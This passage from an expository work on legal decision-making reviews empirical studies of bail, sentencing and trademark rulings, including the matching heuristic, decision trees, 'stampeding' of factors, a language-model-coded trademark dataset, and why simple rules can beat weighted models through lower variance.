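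Franklin's rule also had a flaw. In the table of made-up cues, it gives B a larger weight than A, even though B hardly matters to the court. The court is punitive in 75% of cases with one value of B and 70% with the other, a difference of 5 percentage points, compared with 20 points for A. Leiser and Schatzberg tried using these differences as the weights, which makes A count four times as much as B. This version of the weighing model could work with fewer cues.

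Leiser and Schatzberg ran 50 simulations of each model, each time building it on a random half of the cases and testing it on the other half. When they defined the heuristic's critical values as Dhami had, the improved weighing model did significantly better. When they used the best version of each model, the weighing model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The heuristic used one to three cues on average, depending on the version, while the weighing model used six to nine when the number of cues was not fixed.

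This is a more modest success for the heuristic than the London result. It matched a model that used several times as much information, but it was right in only about 60% of new cases, ten points better than a coin flip. A few facts did not predict these judges' sentences well, and neither did the full set of cues that Leiser and Schatzberg recorded.

The two judges also differed from each other. Across the eleven cues that applied to both, the correlation between their utilization validities was close to zero (r = 0.07), so knowing which cues went with harsh sentences from one judge barely helped predict which did for the other. Judge A also responded to combinations of cues. He or she gave punitive sentences to 89% of Arab defendants who didn't come to court, but the rate was 45% to 49% for Arab defendants who came and for Jewish defendants whether or not they came. The 89% figure is imprecise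 because fewer than 30 Arab defendants were absent. A rule that treats ethnicity and attendance separately would miss this pattern, so Leiser and Schatzberg had to enter the combination as a separate cue. They found no such combinations for Judge B.

Bail decisions in London were much easier to predict than traffic sentences in Israel, most likely because the London magistrates knew how other officials had answered much the same question. A prosecutor who opposes bail is asking for a particular decision, and the court can agree. The cues from the traffic files did not include a recommended sentence. Judge B's two best cues, a serious offence and the presence of a lawyer, each had a utilization validity of just 0.57.

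The way the researchers coded the sentences probably lowered the score as well. They split them at the middle of a severity scale, where a sentence just above the line is almost the same as one just below it, whereas custody and unconditional bail are different decisions. No model could reliably classify sentences so close to the line, particularly when the scale gives fines, suspensions and prison terms weights that the judges probably didn't use. This problem affects the matching heuristic and the weighing model alike, so it can explain why both did badly but not why the heuristic lost its lead.

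### Setting a sentence by counting

The traffic study sorted sentences into two categories because the matching heuristic gives only yes-or-no answers. But a sentence is a quantity, such as the size of a fine or the number of months in prison. In *Predicting Sentencing for Low-Level Crimes*, Bettina von Helversen and Jörg Rieskamp (2009) used a model for quantities called the mapping model. It counts how many relevant facts point towards a higher sentence, groups the case with earlier cases that had the same count, and predicts the typical sentence in that group.

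Suppose a court looks at five facts about a theft, including whether the goods were valuable and whether the defendant had previous convictions. If three of them count against the defendant, and past defendants with three were typically fined €900, the model predicts €900, whichever three they are. The judge doesn't have to decide how many previous convictions are as serious as stealing an expensive watch, the sort of comparison Levy thinks people can't make reliably.

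Von Helversen and Rieskamp tested the mapping model on German trial records for minor property crimes such as theft and fraud, and found that it described the sentences better than the alternatives, including a standard weighted model. As in Dhami's study, a simple rule did better than elaborate weighing. But while the matching heuristic ignores most of the facts and can settle a case on one cue, the mapping model is compensatory. It gives all the relevant facts equal weight, so two minor facts can outweigh a major one.

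If both models are right about their own courts, judges don't all use the same shortcut. That would make sense, because a magistrate deciding on bail can follow a prosecutor's request, but someone choosing a sentence has to place the case on a scale, and remembering what similar cases got is an easy way to do that.

### Why good predictions don't reveal how judges think

Dhami's method soon drew criticism. In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, Bröder (2002) tested Dhami and Ayton's procedure on simulated data and found that its conclusions were not valid. According to Leiser and Schatzberg, Bröder also objected that the comparison between models was unfair. The researcher could try different numbers of cues in the matching heuristic and keep the best, while the weighing models always had to use all the cues. This gave the heuristic an extra free parameter, a setting the researcher could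 adjust to fit the data.

The extra parameter may not have mattered much. When Leiser and Schatzberg fitted the number of cues for the weighing model too, its predictions for new cases did not improve. Testing on new cases also removes some of the extra parameter's advantage, because a setting that only fits chance patterns in the modelling set won't help there.

A bigger difficulty is that different ways of thinking can lead to the same decisions, so we can't tell from a record of decisions which one a magistrate used. The matching heuristic predicts a punitive decision whenever at least one of the cues it searches has its critical value, so the order of the search doesn't affect the prediction. With the three questions from the London court, a magistrate who starts with the police decision and ends with the prosecutor's request will decide every case the same way as one who starts with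 the prosecutor's request. So will a magistrate who always checks all three answers, gives one point for each yes, and acts punitively if the total is at least one. Adding up cues and comparing the total with a threshold is a form of Franklin's rule.

The London study shows that the matching heuristic beat one particular weighted sum, which was at a disadvantage. Each weight is a proportion, so if the cues have values of 0 or 1, as in Leiser and Schatzberg's version, no cue can add more than 1 to the total. Reaching the threshold of 3.52 then takes at least four cues. A prosecutor's objection could never meet it alone, even in a court that always followed the prosecutor. A weighted sum that gave the objection a weight of 4 would reach the threshold on that cue alone. The study is good evidence that a few cues could be decisive in these courts, but much weaker evidence that magistrates checked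 them one at a time and then stopped.

The prosecutor's request could also be a proxy for other facts. If prosecutors and magistrates both weigh the charge, the defendant's record and the defendant's home life, and usually reach the same view, the request would predict the decision very well even if the magistrates ignored it. Dhami found few correlations among the cues presented in court, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a request based on ten facts might be only weakly correlated with each of them.

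Process-tracing experiments try to avoid these problems by making participants open each piece of information separately, so the researcher can see what they look at and when they stop. But Bröder points out in *A methodological comment on behavioral decision research* that process tracing and decision modelling seem to give contradictory results. Neither includes an explicit model of error, and without one it is hard to classify anyone's strategy as compensatory or noncompensatory. If a magistrate departs from the matching heuristic in 8% of cases, the cause may be lapses of attention, or the other facts in those cases may have been strong enough to change the outcome.

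Researchers could learn more from cases designed so that the models predict different decisions. They could write one case in which the prosecutor asks for custody but every other fact strongly favours release, and another in which the prosecutor has no objection to release but every other fact strongly favours custody. A magistrate who relies only on the prosecutor's position will follow it both times. Real courts rarely provide enough of these cases, because prosecutors seldom ask for custody when everything else favours release.

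A defence lawyer who knows that the court nearly always follows the prosecution will try to persuade the prosecutor before the hearing, however the magistrates reach their decisions. How they decide matters more to anyone who wants to change those decisions. If magistrates stop at the first critical value, giving them more information will have no effect, but if they weigh everything and happen to agree with the prosecutor, better information could change their minds.

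### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

The London and Israeli studies each covered only a few hundred decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county used to set bail for misdemeanours (less serious crimes) from a fixed price list, and hearings typically lasted a minute or two. After a civil rights lawsuit, a 2019 settlement required the county to release most people charged with misdemeanours promptly, without a hearing. Six kinds of case still go to a magistrate, including domestic violence, repeat drunk driving and new offences by people already awaiting trial.

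In these hearings, the magistrate chooses between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without upfront payment, and a secured bond, which requires money. To require money in a misdemeanour case, the magistrate must find "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public, but the law gives no formula for deciding when evidence meets that standard. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases that Manchanda and colleagues studied.

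Manchanda and colleagues modelled each magistrate with decision trees that used up to five questions about a case, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger, to make each prediction. These trees are more flexible than fast-and-frugal trees, because the next question can depend on the last answer and there doesn't have to be an exit after each question. A tree with five levels can have up to 32 endpoints. The study therefore tests whether a small set of rules can predict magistrates' decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether magistrates stop at the first decisive cue.

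Many decision trees can predict a magistrate's decisions about equally well, so Manchanda and colleagues collected every tree that scored within 1% of the best one on a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity. If none of a magistrate's good trees predicted a decision correctly, they called that decision "unexplainable". About 18% of all decisions were unexplainable, ranging from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates. The researchers removed these decisions and built a new tree for each magistrate from the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. The researchers conclude that judges mostly behave like algorithms.

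The result depends heavily on removing some of the cases. With all cases included, the best tree reached 85% for only four magistrates, and the median was 78%. The paper gives figures for several magistrates before and after the removal.

| Magistrate | Best tree, all cases | New tree, "unexplainable" cases removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 84% |
| 2 | 70% | 77% |
| 4 | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 83% | 92% |

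Some improvement was inevitable. If a tree predicts 78 of 100 decisions correctly and the researchers remove 18 of the 22 it got wrong, the same tree is right in 78 of the remaining 82, or 95%. The new trees were also allowed to be more complex. Manchanda and colleagues report no test on new cases, so their percentages aren't comparable with the London ones. They acknowledge that the tree for Magistrate 2 is overfitted, with fewer than 20 cases at each of its end points, and it still gets 23% of the decisions wrong.

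They argue that removing the unexplainable decisions is justified because those decisions reflect bad data. They read the records of 100 of them and attributed every one to a mistake on a form, missing information from outside the county, or details that came up in the hearing but were not in the database. Form errors, such as a case where somebody had ticked both kinds of bond, are a good reason to drop a case.

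Some decisions depended on details that weren't recorded. In two family assault cases with the same legal classification, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence was worse. The law intends magistrates to consider such facts, so these cases should stay in any test of whether a few recorded facts predict bail decisions. Manchanda and colleagues also don't describe reading any of the decisions that their trees predicted correctly. Those records might contain just as many errors and unrecorded details, in which case the missing information wouldn't explain why the other decisions were unpredictable.

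The trees that fit well can distinguish refusals from grants, at least in the cases that were left, even though most decisions were refusals. Always predicting a refusal would be right in 82.5% of cases, so 85% accuracy is only a small improvement. But Manchanda and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of a tree's accuracy on refusals and on grants. On that measure, always predicting a refusal scores 50%, while the tree for Magistrate 4 scores 93%.

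The most important facts varied between magistrates. Age was among the important variables for all 21 magistrates, the number of warrants for 19, being African American for 12, and family assault for nine. A variable counted as important if it helped a model reproduce the magistrate's decisions, so being African American could have been standing in for something the data left out. The features Manchanda and colleagues list are mostly about criminal history and don't include the prosecutor's request, although the county records it. So we can't tell whether Houston magistrates follow prosecutors as closely as the London ones seemed to.

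### Would another magistrate have decided the same way?

Manchanda and colleagues also tested how consistent the magistrates were. They had kept only the first decision in each case, so they compared decisions in similar cases. For each pair of magistrates, they took a decision by one, found a similar case decided by the same magistrate and another decided by the colleague, and repeated this about 1,000 times. Magistrates agreed with their own decisions 76% of the time and with a colleague's about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing and conclude that the outcome depends heavily on who hears the case.

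That is true only if chance agreement is about 50%, as it would be if half of the starting decisions were grants. The paper doesn't say that they were. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71). If that is the baseline, agreeing with oneself 76% of the time is only slightly better than chance, and agreeing with a colleague 55% of the time is worse. It is hard to say how consistent these magistrates are without knowing how the researchers sampled the cases. The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because it suggests that magistrates have habits of their own.

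Some of the gap may come from differences in the cases each magistrate received. A computer model given only the facts of a case identified the magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, so the mix of cases differed between magistrates. Removing the unexplainable decisions probably also widened the gap, because it took out the cases in which magistrates departed from their usual pattern.

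Applying one magistrate's trees to another's cases gives further evidence that their habits differ. The trees for Magistrate 16 were wrong about 6% of the time on that magistrate's own cases and much more often on those of Magistrates 1 and 8, though the results were closer for some pairs. The researchers also looked for the kinds of case that divided particular magistrates, and report that the models for Magistrates 4 and 9 give different predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. These predictions may be less reliable for the kinds of defendant that one of the magistrates rarely saw.

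Manchanda and colleagues list consistency over time among their questions but don't test it. Their data run from 2020 to January 2025, and they pool all the years when comparing similar cases. A magistrate who followed a strict rule until 2022 and a lenient one afterwards would look inconsistent, even if they applied each rule perfectly. Testing a tree built from a magistrate's early decisions on the later ones would show whether the rule had changed and how well the trees predict new cases.

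## How two or three factors decide trademark cases

Researchers who study bail and traffic courts must infer from the case files which facts mattered to the judge. American trademark judges make this easier, because they usually go through a list of factors and say which side each one favours.

In a typical case, the owner of a brand name or logo (a mark) sues a business that uses a similar one. The main question is whether consumers are likely to be confused about who makes the defendant's goods. Each of the thirteen federal appeal courts, called circuits, answers it with its own test of six to thirteen factors. Every test includes four factors: how similar the marks are, how closely related the goods are (their "proximity"), how strong the plaintiff's mark is, and whether there is evidence of actual confusion. All but one also include whether the defendant meant to confuse people.

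*An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (Beebe, 2006) explains that the courts' lists of factors developed partly by accident. In a 1961 case, Polaroid argued that it might expand into the defendant's market. The court added that possibility to its list, and four other circuits later adopted it in some form. In another case, the court left customers' carefulness off its list, apparently because the appeal was about whether a few confused customers had been careless. Three circuits still didn't list it when Beebe wrote.

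### A five-question tree

Beebe collected federal trial-court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that applied one of these tests. He left out some groups, such as counterfeiting cases, where the answer is usually obvious, and ended up with 331 opinions. He coded all of them himself, which he acknowledges is a significant limitation. To analyze how the factors relate to the outcome, he mostly used the 192 opinions in which the judge either ruled on a preliminary injunction (an order to stop using the mark until the trial) or decided the case after a trial without a jury. Plaintiffs won 102 of the 192, so always predicting that the plaintiff wins would be right 53% of the time.

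The judge's finding on similarity predicts the result much better than that. If we predict that the plaintiff wins only when the judge found that similarity favoured confusion, we get 173 of the 192 opinions right, or 90%. Adding the proximity of the goods raises this to 96%, and a fast-and-frugal tree that uses all five of the common factors raises it to 97%.

| Question, in order | Opinions that reach it | Opinions that exit here | Prediction | Correct |
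|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the similarity of the marks favour confusion? | 192 | 71 (no) | Defendant wins | 71 |
| Did the defendant intend to confuse? | 121 | 65 (yes) | Plaintiff wins | 65 |
| Does the evidence of actual confusion favour the plaintiff? | 56 | 21 (yes) | Plaintiff wins | 21 |
| Does the proximity of the goods count against confusion? | 35 | 13 (yes) | Defendant wins | 12 |
| Does the strength of the plaintiff's mark favour confusion? | 22 | 12 (yes) | Plaintiff wins | 11 |
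| | | 10 (no) | Defendant wins | 6 |

The tree classifies 186 opinions correctly, using an average of 2.22 questions. We can calculate from Beebe's figures that similarity and proximity alone classify 184 correctly, so intent, actual confusion and strength together add only two. Beebe chose the order of questions that best fitted these opinions and didn't test the tree on others, so its accuracy on new cases may be slightly below 97%.

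In these opinions, no plaintiff who failed to win on similarity won the case, whatever the other factors showed, even though judges often say that no single factor decides the test. Similarity therefore works as a noncompensatory factor. This doesn't have to mean that judges are taking a shortcut. It is hard to see how consumers could confuse two marks that don't look, sound or feel alike, so a judge who carefully weighed every factor would probably also rule against nearly all of these plaintiffs.

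Plaintiffs won in 84% of the 121 opinions in which the judge found that similarity favoured confusion. Judges found bad faith, meaning an intent to confuse, in 67 of the 192 opinions, and the plaintiff won in 65 of those. In the other two, the judge thought the marks were too different. In one further opinion, the plaintiff won on both similarity and intent but still lost the case. An appeal court reversed that ruling, and Beebe excluded it along with the five other opinions that were reversed.

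The influence of intent is surprising, because shoppers can't see a defendant's motives. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, has called intent "largely irrelevant" to whether consumers will be confused. Yet when trial judges there found bad faith, they ruled for the plaintiff about as often as judges elsewhere did.

Plaintiffs won the test in 64% of the opinions from the Ninth Circuit but 37% of those from the Second. Beebe takes such differences as a sign that different tests lead to different outcomes. But both circuits typically use eight factors, and he found no significant difference between circuits in how judges apply the similarity factor. Plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit may have had stronger cases.

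### Stampeding

A judge who has decided a case on two factors still has to write about the others. Appeals courts can send a case back if the judge skips one, and Beebe found that the average opinion left out fewer than 10% of the factors on its list. He argues that this leads to "stampeding," in which judges decide the outcome on a few core factors and then find that the rest point the same way.

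He measures this with a stampede score, which is the share of factors that favour confusion minus the share that don't. If a judge finds that seven of eight factors favour confusion, the score is 7/8 − 1/8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that every factor favoured the plaintiff, −1 means that none did, and 0 means an even split.

In the 102 opinions where the judge found confusion likely, the average score was .723, close to seven factors for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. In the 90 where the judge didn't, it was −.458, or roughly two for the plaintiff and six for the defendant. Every factor favoured the plaintiff in 28 of the 78 preliminary-injunction opinions that found confusion likely, and every factor favoured the defendant in 11 of the 68 that didn't. The side with fewer factors won in only 18 of the full 331 opinions.

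Beebe offers several reasons why the scores are more extreme when plaintiffs win. People rarely sue unless at least a few factors favour them, so even a losing plaintiff usually has some factors in their favour. An injunction also forces a business to change what it is doing, so a judge may want especially strong support for it in case of an appeal. Finally, he thinks that some findings, above all bad faith, lead judges to decide other factors the same way. In 34 of the 49 opinions in which the judge found both bad faith and actual confusion, every factor favoured the plaintiff.

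The evidence about bad faith is weaker than it looks because the score includes the intent factor. When plaintiffs won, the average score was .826 if the judge had found bad faith and .422 if the judge had found that intent counted against confusion, a gap of about .40. But in an eight-factor test, changing one factor from against to in favour raises the score by .25 on its own. Only the remaining .15 or so could come from bad faith affecting the other factors, and some of that could mean that defendants who act in bad faith tend to have worse cases.

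### Why the factors might line up

Beebe explains stampeding with coherence-based reasoning, Dan Simon's theory of the coherence effect described earlier. According to the theory, the evidence leads a judge towards a conclusion, and the emerging conclusion changes how the judge sees the evidence, until the arguments for one side all look strong and those for the other all look weak.

A judge who becomes convinced that the defendant was trying to cheat may start to see the marks as more alike and the customers as less careful. A common comparison is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that can be seen in two ways. Seeing one corner as the nearest determines how you see all the others.

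On Simon's account, the shift happens before the decision and helps to produce it, rather than being a justification invented afterwards, so the judge sincerely believes that the factors line up. A judge who privately thinks a factor is neutral, but writes that it favours the plaintiff to protect the ruling on appeal, would produce the same opinion and therefore the same stampede score. Telling judges to be more candid could help with the second judge but not the first.

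There is also an innocent explanation, which is that the factors overlap. If two companies sell competing products, they probably sell them in the same shops and advertise in the same places. Where circuits list the similarity of sales outlets separately from the proximity of the goods, judges reached the same finding on both in 74% of opinions. For advertising methods, the figure was 66%. Intent overlaps with similarity too, because the law lets judges infer bad faith when the defendant knew of the plaintiff's mark and chose a similar one. In the full sample, judges found bad faith in 102 opinions and relied at least partly on this inference in 58 of them.

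If the factors overlap this much, a careful and unbiased judge will often find that nearly all of them favour the same side. We would therefore expect a high stampede score both from judges who bend the factors and from judges who assess them honestly. The overlap is also one reason a judge might safely ignore some of the factors.

The best evidence that judges bend the factors comes from two minor ones. One is whether the plaintiff is likely to "bridge the gap" by expanding into the defendant's market. In 44 opinions, judges said this was irrelevant, often because the two businesses already competed. In 20 of those, the judge still counted it in favour of confusion because there was no gap to bridge, which counts the closeness of the goods twice.

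The other factor is the quality of the defendant's goods. Some judges reason that poor goods will damage the plaintiff's reputation, and others that goods of similar quality are easier to confuse. Both arguments favour the plaintiff, and 21 opinions accepted both. Beebe calls this factor "utterly pliable". Judges could easily use it to support a decision they have already made, although its pliability doesn't prove that they do.

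When judges found the marks dissimilar, which was enough to decide the case, they often seem to have resisted the temptation to make the ruling look stronger by finding more of the other factors against the plaintiff. The average score in these opinions was only −.502.

### Four thousand decisions, read by a language model

Later studies also find that a few factors predict the result, though the factors differ somewhat from study to study. Lim, in *Trademark Confusion Revealed* (2022), hand-coded 188 cases from 2016 to 2021 and concluded that courts mainly rely on three factors: actual confusion, the similarity of the marks and how closely the goods compete. According to Lim, judges shorten the test when they "economize" by analysing only a handful of factors, or "fold" one factor into another, for example by treating where the goods are sold as part of how closely they compete.

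Skipping a factor is more open than stampeding, because the judge doesn't have to find that it favours anyone. Lim also reports that appeal courts upheld the lower court in over 80% of appeals, and says that appeal courts are complicit in the practice. That rate suggests they tolerate it, but is little evidence of whether the decisions were right. We would also need to know how often they uphold judges who go through every factor.

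The largest study, law professor Thomas Reichert's *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, examined about 4,000 decisions from 2000 to 2025 by the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the part of the US Patent and Trademark Office that hears disputes over registering marks. In every case, one party was trying to block or cancel another's registration. The board uses a thirteen-factor list from a 1973 case involving the chemical company DuPont.

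Coding thirteen factors in thousands of decisions by hand would take too long, so Reichert used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. He gave the model one decision at a time, with detailed instructions defining each factor. It had to identify every comparison between marks, since one decision can contain several, and score each factor from −5 (strongly against confusion) to +5 (strongly in favour). It also had to quote the passage that supported each score, so a human could check it quickly, and flag unusual decisions for review. Reichert used a setting that reduces random variation in the answers. He describes spot checks but gives no figure for how often the model agreed with human coders.

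A statistical model that used only the scores for the marks and the goods classified 99.37% of outcomes correctly. Using all thirteen factors raised this to 99.79%. Reichert then tried a simpler rule, which predicts confusion if the marks and the goods both favour it and no confusion otherwise. It was right in 99.52% of 4,757 comparisons.

| Similarity of the marks | Relatedness of the goods | Comparisons | Board found confusion likely |
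|---|---|---|---|
| Favours confusion | Favours confusion | 3,405 | 3,386 |
| Favours confusion | Against | 537 | 3 |
| Against | Favours confusion | 538 | 1 |
| Against | Against | 277 | 0 |

Several of the paper's claims don't match its figures. Reichert writes that the board never found confusion likely when the marks were dissimilar, but his table shows one such case. He says the simple rule outperforms the statistical models, but it beats only the two-factor one. He also describes a nearly even split between findings of confusion and no confusion, but in his table the board found confusion likely in 71% of comparisons. Always predicting confusion would therefore be right 71% of the time instead of about half. The rule does far better than either baseline, so these discrepancies don't overturn the main result, but someone should check the data before relying on the exact percentages.

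In exceptional cases, other factors can decide the outcome. The board found confusion likely between TREK bicycles and TREK snack bars, despite the difference in goods, because shoppers who saw the bars in a bike shop might assume a connection. In a dispute over the name EL BURRO, the services were identical, but eleven other Mexican restaurants already used the name. The board treated that as decisive and found no likelihood of confusion.

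Reichert's results don't establish his conclusion that the other eleven factors are "decorative", because those factors may affect the two that matter. Evidence that two products are sold in the same shops, for example, could persuade the board that the goods are related. Once the statistical model includes the board's conclusion about the goods, adding the evidence about shops won't improve its predictions, even if that evidence was the reason for the conclusion.

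The studies also differ on actual confusion, which is one of Lim's three main factors but had no detectable effect of its own in Reichert's data. The type of case probably explains much of this difference. Evidence of actual confusion is often missing in disputes over registering a mark, and it counted for or against confusion in only 16.3% of the board's comparisons.

### Predicting a decision from the judge's own findings

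Accuracy above 99% is unusually high for a model of human decisions. The best result from the London bail courts was about 92%, and the Israeli traffic sentences were barely predictable. Part of the reason is that the predictors in the trademark studies are the judge's own findings, written in the same opinion as the result. In the London courts, by contrast, a prosecutor's request for custody came before the magistrates' decision.

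Predicting a trademark ruling from the judge's findings on each factor is a bit like predicting a student's grade from the teacher's comments. The comments might match the grade almost perfectly, but we wouldn't know whether the teacher based the grade on those faults or looked for faults to justify a grade already chosen. Similarly, a judge may rule for the plaintiff because she finds the marks similar, or may describe them as similar because she has already decided that the plaintiff should win.

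Beebe himself warns that his trees may not show how judges reasoned, and that the outcome may have influenced the factors as much as the reverse. This makes his two main claims hard to combine. The trees suggest that a few core findings drive the result, while stampeding means that judges adjust their findings to fit the result. If judges adjust the minor factors, they may adjust the core ones too. Similarity is a likely example, since he calls that inquiry "frustratingly nebulous".

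Reichert makes the same objection to one of the thirteen factors, the "extent of potential confusion". It predicts outcomes well, but he dismisses this as tautological because the factor more or less restates the conclusion. His objection is fair, but it also applies to some degree to his two main factors. When the board finds that two marks create a similar commercial impression, it is already close to concluding that people will confuse them.

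The way he collected the data could make this worse, because he gave the language model each full decision, including the outcome, before it scored the factors. If the board's discussion of the goods was vague, the outcome could have pushed the model's score towards the winning side. Beebe also knew the outcomes when he coded the opinions in his study, but he mostly recorded which side the judge said a factor favoured, which leaves less room for interpretation than a scale from −5 to +5. Removing the conclusions before giving the decisions to the model would have been an easy safeguard.

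We can get a rough sense of the problem from findings that leave judges less room for interpretation, such as whether the marks were identical or just similar and whether the goods competed. Beebe reports how often plaintiffs won under each of these findings.

| Marks | Goods | Opinions | Plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Competing | 59 | 88% |
| Similar | Competing | 98 | 81% |
| Identical | Not competing | 11 | 36% |
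| Similar | Not competing | 28 | 21% |

Whether the goods compete clearly matters. A rule that predicts a plaintiff win whenever the goods compete would be right in about 82% of these 196 opinions, compared with 72% for always predicting a plaintiff win. That is an improvement, but it is well below 96% or 99%. The comparison is rough because some of these opinions rule on requests to decide a case without a trial, and because whether goods compete is still partly a matter of judgment.

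A better test would measure the predictors independently of the decision. Researchers could show the marks and descriptions of the goods to people who don't know how the case ended, ask them to rate how similar the marks are and how similar the goods are, and see how well those ratings predict the ruling. If the ratings predicted it nearly as well as the judge's own findings do, the evidence for a two-factor rule would be much stronger.

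### The best factors or the easiest ones?

Beebe asks whether judges' decisions are flawed if they rest on only two or three factors, and answers "very likely no". He argues that judges save effort by looking at only a few factors and stay accurate by choosing the most decisive ones. He compares this to take-the-best, which can match or beat more complicated methods in some settings, and calls it a sign of human ingenuity.

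Levy replies that judges may pick the factors that are easiest to assess, which aren't necessarily the most valid. This is a real gap in the argument, because take-the-best relies on cue validity and Beebe measured only utilization validity. A factor can be decisive because it is informative, or because it is easy to use and judges habitually rely on it.

Both explanations are plausible for the similarity of the marks. A judge can compare two marks in a minute, and their similarity is obviously relevant to whether people will confuse them. The same is true of the similarity of the goods. We therefore can't tell from judges' reliance on these two factors whether Beebe or Levy is right.

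Intent is a better test, and here Beebe's views support Levy. Bad faith can be easy to assess, because judges can often infer it from facts they already have. Some courts argue that it is also informative, because a business that tries to confuse customers probably knows how to do it. Beebe calls the assumption that such attempts succeed "facile" and thinks bad faith has too much influence on the result. His general defence of judges therefore doesn't extend to intent, the second question in his tree. He also says that tests with eight or ten factors seem too demanding for judges, which is close to Levy's idea of factor overload.

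Unlike the answers to many legal questions, whether consumers are likely to confuse two trademarks is something researchers could at least estimate. Beebe describes the multifactor test as a substitute for an ideal survey of everyone who might see the two marks. But only 65 of the 331 opinions discussed a real survey, and only 34 accepted one as credible. In 24 of those 34, the ruling agreed with the survey.

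That is the closest these studies come to measuring accuracy, but it is a weak measure. The parties paid for the surveys and chose which ones to submit, and a judge who had already decided the case may have been more willing to believe a survey that supported the decision. To settle the dispute between Beebe and Levy, researchers would have to run independent surveys on the marks in many decided cases. They could then check which factors best predict consumer confusion and whether judges rely on those factors.

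## Why ignoring information can improve accuracy

Beebe defended trademark judges by comparing them to take-the-best, which can match or beat methods that weigh every cue. Those methods usually estimate their weights from past cases, and estimates from only a few cases are partly wrong. A rule with fewer weights to estimate makes fewer of these errors, which can improve accuracy more than leaving out information reduces it.

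### Where prediction errors come from

Suppose 25% of released defendants without a fixed address miss their next hearing, compared with 20% of those who have one. A court doesn't know these rates and has records of only 20 past defendants from each group. It can estimate a separate rate for each group, or ignore the address and use one rate for everyone.

The separate estimates are right on average, but any one may be far off. Of the 20 defendants without an address, we would expect five to miss a hearing, but three or seven could easily do so, which would give an estimate of 15% or 35%. The overall rate is steadier because it draws on all 40 cases, but it averages 22.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too low for defendants without an address and 2.5 too high for the others.

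To compare the two methods, statisticians square the gap between each prediction and what happened, then average over all the samples the court might have had and all the defendants it might see next. Let *y* be the outcome (1 if the defendant misses the hearing, 0 if not), *p* the true rate, *e* the court's estimate, and *m* the average estimate over all possible samples. Then:

y − e = (y − p) + (p − m) + (m − e)

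When we square this and take the average, the cross terms disappear, because y − p and m − e both average zero and are unrelated to each other. That leaves the breakdown of total error given earlier, in exact form:

expected squared error = (p − m)² + average of (m − e)² + average of (y − p)²

Here (p − m)² is the squared statistical bias, the average of (m − e)² is the variance, and the average of (y − p)² is the irreducible noise. The noise remains even for someone who knows the true rate, because a defendant with a 25% risk either turns up or doesn't. For the court in the example, the figures in squared percentage points are:

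| Method | Past cases of each kind | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 20 | 0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| One overall rate | 20 | 6.3 | 43.4 | 49.7 |
| Separate rates | 200 | 0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| One overall rate | 200 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 10.6 |

With 20 past cases of each kind, the court predicts better by ignoring the address, even though the address matters. With 200, ignoring it makes the predictions worse, and the two methods are equally accurate at about 139. Most of the error in predicting what one defendant will do comes from noise, which adds roughly 1,740 to every row and which neither method can reduce.

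*Homo Heuristicus* (2009) shows the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations and tested how well each curve predicted the rest. Allowing more bends made each curve fit its sample better, but beyond a certain point its predictions got worse because it was following chance ups and downs. They then invented a temperature pattern so that they would know the true curve. A curve too simple to match the true one still predicted better than a very flexible curve that could match it.

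Not every simplification helps. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of bias in machine learning, stresses that the choice of bias matters enormously. If the true rates in the example were 40% and 10%, the overall rate would be 15 points off for both groups. Its squared bias alone would be 225, so ignoring the address would be a bad mistake even with only 20 cases of each kind.

### When one cue outweighs the rest

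Ignoring the weaker cues doesn't reduce accuracy if they could never have changed the answer. The table uses the Adams and Brown example again to compare take-the-best with two sets of weights. The three yes-or-no cues, in order of importance, are an earlier missed hearing, a serious charge and no fixed address.

| How the defendants differ | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 3, 2, 2 | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
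| Adams missed a hearing; Brown faces a serious charge | Adams, 4 to 2 | Adams, 3 to 2 | Adams |
| Adams missed a hearing; Brown faces a serious charge and has no address | Adams, 4 to 3 | Brown, 4 to 3 | Adams |
| Adams faces a serious charge; Brown has no address | Adams, 2 to 1 | Tie, 2 to 2 | Adams |

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with full weighing because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 don't meet this condition, so the two methods pick different defendants when both weaker cues oppose the strongest one.

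If the cues make their mistakes independently of each other, the best cue is probably right when its odds of being right are larger than the other cues' odds multiplied together, even if they all oppose it. A cue with a validity of 0.9 is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so its odds are 9. Validities of 0.7 and 0.6 give odds of about 2.3 and 1.5, which multiply to 3.5. Since 9 is larger, the best cue is probably right even when the other two oppose it. But if the validities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the best cue has odds of 4 and the other two have combined odds of 5.4, so the best cue is right only 42% of the time when both oppose it.

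The full condition is strict and held in only four of the 20 real datasets examined in *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008). Even where it fails, the failure may affect few cases. If half of all defendants have each of the three characteristics, and the characteristics are unrelated, both weaker cues oppose the strongest in only one of every 32 pairs of defendants.

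Wang and colleagues describe a survey of 51 datasets by Özgür Şimşek, who counted the pairs for which take-the-best and a weighted sum had to agree. They must agree when the weights meet the condition, when one option scores at least as high on every cue and higher on at least one, or when one option's running total of cue values down the list is never behind the other's and is ahead at some point. In half of the datasets, at least one of these held for more than 90% of pairs. When Şimşek reduced every cue to a yes or no, the figure rose to 97%.

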